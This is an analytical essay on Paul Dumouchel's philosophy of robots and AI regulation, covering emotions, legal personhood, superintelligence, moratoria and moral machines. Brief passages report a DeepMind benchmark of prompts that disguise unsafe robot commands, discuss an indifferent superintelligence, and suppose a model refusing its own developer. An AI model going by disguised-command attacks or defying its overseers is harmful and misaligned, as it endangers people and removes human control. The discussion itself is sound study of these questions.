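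DeLancey disliked the book intensely. He was not a neutral reader, since Damiano and Dumouchel cite his 2002 book on emotions as an example of the view they reject. His review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* accuses them of being on the side of Stacey, a computer program that phones him every day. It pretends to drop the phone, laughs nervously, apologizes, and tries to sell him a holiday. DeLancey says that Stacey is simpler than a bacterium, and that its owners keep running it only because it exploits people's sympathy for other human beings. He argues that deleting every copy would improve the world and harm nobody, because Stacey can't suffer.

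He thinks they end up there because they treat emotions as relations between agents. He points out that people feel many emotions alone, such as terror in a flood or anger at a cow that has trampled the flowers. Everyone has also faked an emotion, which is possible only because what a person shows can differ from what they feel. DeLancey even argues that coordination depends on inner states. If he sees from a distance that Tom is angry and Steve is happy, each alone and unaware of him, he knows which one to approach. He says neither man could have the emotion he has just observed if the book's theory were right.

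He then argues that the theory leads to an absurd conclusion. A dog deserves some moral respect because it has emotions. If having an emotion only means taking part in an emotional exchange, and if living with a robot is like a child's life with a stuffed toy, as the book suggests, then people owe the stuffed toy respect too.

The toy is the easiest case to answer. Dumouchel and Damiano can deny that taking part in an exchange entitles anything to moral respect, and Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that he finds debates about robot rights meaningless. The 2020 paper also distinguishes robots from stuffed toys, which comfort people but don't respond to them. Dumouchel and Damiano would still have to explain why the dog deserves respect, and the obvious explanation is that it can suffer, which is a fact about the dog rather than its relationships. Damiano makes their position harder to defend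 in her part of the 2018 paper, where she calls the rape of a robot "the violation of an agent".

They also have a good answer about Stacey, although they don't reply to the review directly in either joint paper. They hold that "sincerity is consistency", and Stacey's friendliness lasts only as long as there is a chance of a sale. By their test Stacey is insincere, and they can condemn it without asking what it feels. They could add that Stacey pretends to be human, whereas most people can tell that Paro is a machine, although someone with dementia may not be able to.

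DeLancey's last example is harder to answer. He imagines robots that smile at their owners and praise them constantly while feeling nothing, until some owners neglect other people for the robot's sake. Such a robot is consistent, so by the same test it is sincere. Dumouchel and Damiano can still object to the neglect. But suppose a widow misses her sister's birthday because she thinks the robot will be lonely without her. The natural reply is that it won't be, because it doesn't feel anything. Dumouchel could say this, since he agrees that robots have no emotions, but he would then be using "lonely" for something that goes on inside a person, which is the everyday idea of emotion he set out to replace.

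## After Living with Robots: his views on artificial intelligence and its regulation

Dumouchel has been a visiting professor at the University of Cagliari in Sardinia since 2019. He also moved back to Montreal, probably by May 2023, when he signed a review from UQAM. According to Huby and Ervas, he is affiliated with UQAM's philosophy department and is a visiting researcher at the Université de Montréal's centre for research in public law. The Cyberjustice Laboratory, a Montreal group that studies technology in the justice system, lists him as a researcher on a large project and links him to the part about the ethical and political issues of AI.

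In these years he wrote more about artificial intelligence in general than about robots. The 2025 interview seems to be his latest statement on the subject.

### Human and artificial intelligence

In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, Dumouchel (2019) argued that no single scale ranks human and artificial intelligence. IQ tests measure a loose collection of abilities, such as memory and reading, and combine them into one number, which encourages people to think of intelligence as one thing. Artificial intelligence is also a loose collection of techniques. A program may spot a certain cancer as well as a doctor does, but that compares only one skill. Dumouchel finds it odd to ask whether AI can surpass people, since people build computers, like cranes, to do what they can't do well themselves, such as calculating quickly and accurately.

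He prefers to compare humans and machines by embodiment, autonomy and judgment. By embodiment he means how something is present in the world, more than whether it is made of flesh or silicon. A person is in one place at a time and acts there, where others can see who acted. What happens there can also hurt her, so she takes an interest in it. Most AI systems aren't anywhere in particular. The program that approves a cash withdrawal can do nothing without the cables, the cash machine and the people who fill it with notes. Dumouchel calls such a program an "analytical agent", a mathematical object that people pick out from a larger system and treat as responsible for what the system does.

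One such program can judge a million people from a single point of view. Suppose a woman with a gap in her CV applies to fifty firms. Somebody will probably overlook the gap if each firm has its own recruiter, but if all fifty use the same screening program, it will reject her every time. Dumouchel refers to Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which three people who foresee the future sometimes disagree, and complains that AI offers no minority report. This is one of the best points in the paper, but it depends on how many firms share a program. Firms could also run several different programs and have a person review the cases where the results differ.

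Dumouchel compares the autonomy of a tiger with that of a robotic lawnmower. The tiger is autonomous in the jungle but not in a zoo, and the mower only on a suitable lawn with a charging station. Adapting means surviving and reproducing for the tiger, while for the mower it means whatever the designer decided, which is cutting the grass. Dumouchel doesn't think machines have to be like this, but he says people want "mechanical slaves" and would not welcome a machine that criticized them or refused to work.

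Judgment sometimes means applying a rule, which machines do very well. But someone also has to decide whether the rule applies. A second rule could settle that, but then someone has to decide whether that rule applies, and eventually a person must judge without a rule. Sometimes a person sees that a case that breaks the existing rules should become the model for a new one, as a court may do when it sets a precedent. People often judge badly, but Dumouchel points out that they can recognize bad judgment and argue about it.

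Dumouchel thought that the AI systems of 2019 couldn't judge without a rule, partly because each had only one point of view. He gave no experiment to support this, and it fits language models poorly, since they learn from the writings of millions of people who disagree. He called it an open question whether future systems would come closer to human intelligence, and did not rule out that people might one day have moral obligations to them.

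### Legal persons

Dumouchel's case against legal rights for machines also relies on their lack of a single body. He made it in a May 2023 review of *Not Quite Like Us?*, an essay by Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. People who favour such rights usually point to how intelligent the machines are. Dumouchel replies that the law doesn't base rights on intelligence, since it protects people with severe intellectual disabilities or dementia. When someone cheats an old man out of his savings, a court doesn't first assess how well the victim can reason. This shows that a person can have rights without much intelligence, but not that a very intelligent machine should have none, because there may be more than one good reason to grant rights.

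His other argument is about identity. He imagines a criminal called Robert Bob, who sets fire to his house in Florida with his wife inside, hacks the hospital's computers to kill her after she survives, embezzles millions from a real estate company and teaches mathematics online at an English university. The police catch him after a bar fight in Canada, where his wife's sister recognizes him. There is someone to charge because he has had the same body throughout. If ChatGPT had done all this, it would be unclear what to put on trial, because the computing behind a single answer happens in several places at once, while the same program is answering thousands of other people.

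But companies are legal persons, and they don't have a single body either. A bank can operate in forty countries, and a court can still fine it because it has a registered name and assets. A state could register AI systems in the same way. Dumouchel's last question, about who would gain, is a stronger objection to that proposal. A firm could register its trading program as a separate person with hardly any money, and then blame the program when it ruined the firm's customers.

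### Superintelligence

Dumouchel dismisses the fear that a superintelligent machine will enslave or eliminate humanity. In 2019 he called such questions "opium for the people", because they distract from what companies and governments already do with AI. He thinks the fear assumes a single scale of intelligence on which machines will eventually overtake people, and he denies that such a scale exists.

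The danger doesn't depend on such a scale, however. A machine could be hopeless at comforting a child and still be better than people at breaking into computers, making money and persuading strangers to help it. Dumouchel accepts comparisons of particular skills like these. Robert Bob used many of them in his career, and Dumouchel says AI could already have done everything in it except drive the rented car and fight in the bar. If he is right, a machine that could do it all in a thousand places at once is worrying, especially since he also thinks the police would have nobody to arrest.

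In *AI and Regulation an Analysis*, Dumouchel (2023) argues that an artificial agent has no interests of its own and can't step outside its role. He even says such agents solve the economists' principal–agent problem, in which an employee uses his position for his own benefit instead of his employer's.

Yet the same paper explains how a machine can do harm without wanting anything. The machine works within a simplified model of the world and can't take account of anything its designers left out. The program in a cash machine, for example, is indifferent to whether a thief takes the money or a short circuit starts a fire. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Dumouchel cites as an example of ranking humans against machines, is largely about this kind of indifference in a far more powerful machine, which would pursue the goal people gave it and disregard whatever they forgot to mention.

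Dumouchel could still argue that no machine can do enough different things to be so dangerous. He wrote in 2023 that an artificial agent can do only the task it was designed for. On 7 September of that year he asked ChatGPT whether it could emulate an autopilot, and it answered that it could not emulate any other system. He concluded that it could only "talk, talk, talk", though he added in a footnote that a newer version could apparently accept images.

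This evidence is now out of date. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that turns images and written instructions into a robot's movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable model of this kind. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), says that DeepMind tried it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette.

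### Moratoria and medicines

*AI and Regulations*, which Dumouchel published in the journal *AI* in November 2023, starts from the claim that in a sense there is no such thing as AI. There are programs, sensors, data centres and phones, which people use for very different purposes. He had made a similar claim about technology in general in *The Impacts of Technology* (2019), where he called it a myth that technology is an outside force acting on people, because technology is the form their own activity takes.

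This is one reason he rejected the moratorium on AI research that Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and many others supported in 2023. He asked whether it would stop all research, including new mathematics, or only work on language models. He also objected that it set no condition for resuming research and would have the industry regulate itself. Companies that agreed to it would look responsible, and he wasn't sure anyone should take their word for it.

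His first complaint is unfair. The open letter that Bengio and Musk signed, which the Future of Life Institute released in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they didn't stop quickly. Dumouchel is right about how the pause would end, though, since six months is a length of time and not a test that a laboratory could pass or fail.

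In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

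The estimate gives Dumouchel a very strong example of self-regulation achieving very little. But it is for one company acting alone, and a pause that bound every company might do much more. Amodei also halted the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. So a company can set a condition for ending a voluntary pause, although here Anthropic decides whether it has met the condition.

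The halt on releases is close to what Dumouchel recommends. He thinks rules should apply when a product is released to the public. Regulators pay most attention to a new drug when somebody wants to give it to patients, and he thinks they should treat a product like ChatGPT similarly.

He also compares AI with research on viruses, but that comparison supports stricter rules than he wants. Regulators care about what happens in virus laboratories because viruses can escape, and they worry most about experiments that could make a virus more contagious. An AI model may also do serious harm before its release, if someone steals it or its developer misuses it. If so, Dumouchel's reasoning would justify rules for AI research too.

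### Artificial moral agents

Dumouchel is equally sceptical of controlling AI through ethics. Some ethicists warn that AI will weaken people's ability to think for themselves. He thinks such fears are often reasonable, but critics said the same of television, newspapers and the theatre, and Plato said it of writing. A regulator therefore learns little about AI in particular from the warning.

Other ethicists want to build artificial moral agents, machines programmed to follow ethical rules in their decisions. Dumouchel denies that such machines would be moral. People can break a law or argue that it is unjust, which is part of how laws change, but a program can't disobey its code on principle. If it fails to follow an instruction, it has malfunctioned. He concludes that programming ethics into machines would turn their designers' moral opinions into rules that nobody can resist.

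Trained language models complicate this, because they often decline to do what people tell them. In 2019 Dumouchel said that people didn't want machines that refused a task because they judged it wrong. Developers now want machines to refuse some tasks, and they measure how reliably the machines do so. 凤凰网科技 reports that DeepMind released a test of hundreds of prompts that disguise unsafe commands to robots as normal requests. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of these attacks, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. Programmers can't write a rule for every possible disguise, so the model has to work out whether to refuse a request. That looks a lot like deciding whether a rule applies, which Dumouchel said was difficult for machines.

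He could reply that when the model refuses a user's request, it is still following Google's instructions. In 2023 he noticed that ChatGPT refused to tell jokes about women or Indians but would tell them about Englishmen. He presumed that its developers had trained it to avoid statements about particular groups and had not given it a general rule against bias.

This reply gets stronger as the refusals become more reliable. A determined user can get around the company's opinion of what a robot should do if an attack works 18 per cent of the time, but mostly can't if it works 0.5 per cent of the time. Reliable refusals are welcome when the command is dangerous, as in DeepMind's test, but a company could use the same training to enforce opinions that many of its users reject.

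A machine that refused its own developer would be a harder case for Dumouchel. He would have to call the refusal a malfunction. But he also says that an agent acts morally only if it could have acted immorally, and a trained model may refuse a request one time and accept it another. To deny that such a machine is a moral agent, he needs his other condition, that a moral agent must have something at stake in what it does. His argument therefore depends more on that condition than on the claim that code can't be resisted.

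### Joint cognitive systems and power

Dumouchel takes his own proposal from engineering. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who studied automation in places such as factories and hospitals, treat a person and a machine working on a shared task as one unit, which they call a joint cognitive system. For this to work, the person has to know what the machine is doing, why, and what it will probably do next. Someone who rewords an internet search until the results are useful is already part of such a system.

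His example of getting it wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane had software to correct its angle when the nose rose too steeply, and two planes crashed after the software malfunctioned. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that the pilots couldn't override it, and that the pilots and the software each lacked the information the other had. He is not quite right about the override, because the pilots could cut power to the motor moving the tail. But before the first crash Boeing hadn't told pilots that the software existed, which strengthens his point about information.

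Dumouchel thinks scientists already work with machines in the right way. A gene sequencer handles far more data than a person could, but biologists decide whether an odd result is noise or a discovery. This view comes from his background in the philosophy of science, and he would like the rest of society to treat machines' output as critically as scientists do.

Companies and governments use AI more often to replace people than to help them. Suppose a welfare office employs three hundred clerks, some of whom will hesitate to cut off a family in December over a missing form. If a program replaces the clerks, the program will cut off every such family, and those families can only choose from a menu on a website. Dumouchel concludes that automation gives more power to those who control the machines. He considers this a design choice, because the office could have bought a program that helped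 the clerks and left the decisions to them.

He says less about the disadvantages of leaving decisions to people. A clerk with discretion can act out of spite as well as mercy, and some families might prefer the program. His proposal needs some way to check the clerks as well as the machines, which the 2023 paper doesn't provide.

He distrusts much talk about ethics for a related reason. He told Huby and Ervas that it often hides political decisions and keeps some people out of them. Suppose a hospital asks its ethics committee whether robots may replace the night nurses. The committee may discuss patients' dignity thoughtfully without consulting the nurses, who could lose their jobs.

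In the same interview, Dumouchel worries more about systems like ChatGPT than about robots. Paro, the robot seal, interacts with a few people in one room, while ChatGPT answers millions at once, which gives its owners great influence over what people know. He says it gives everyone the same response, although he wrote in 2023 that it may answer the same question differently each time. His concern still applies if the answers vary, because one company decides how much they can vary.

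But his contrast between robots and chatbots may not last. He told Huby and Ervas that he expected no major breakthrough in social robotics in the immediate future. Robots are heavy and need energy, and he thought a breakthrough would require a new way of building them. The journal received the interview in January 2025, so he probably said this in 2024.

Less than two years later, DeepMind tested its new model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网科技, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but DeepMind didn't say how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

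Sorting brackets isn't social robotics, because brackets don't respond to anyone, and the trial fits Dumouchel's remark that developers had turned from artificial companions to devices that meet immediate needs. But better hands would matter a great deal to a social robot. A robot that could help a widow serve lunch or wrap a present for her grandson would share a task with her, which Dumouchel found lacking in Paro. DeepMind's model has already served food and tied bows in the laboratory. His forecast about social robots still looks right, but limited dexterity is becoming less of an obstacle to them.

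If such robots do reach nursing homes, they may raise the same problem he associates with ChatGPT. DeepMind offers the model to its robotics partners, so robots from different manufacturers can run on it. One company could then decide how residents' robots behave in both Cagliari and Kyoto, even if the robots have different faces and names.
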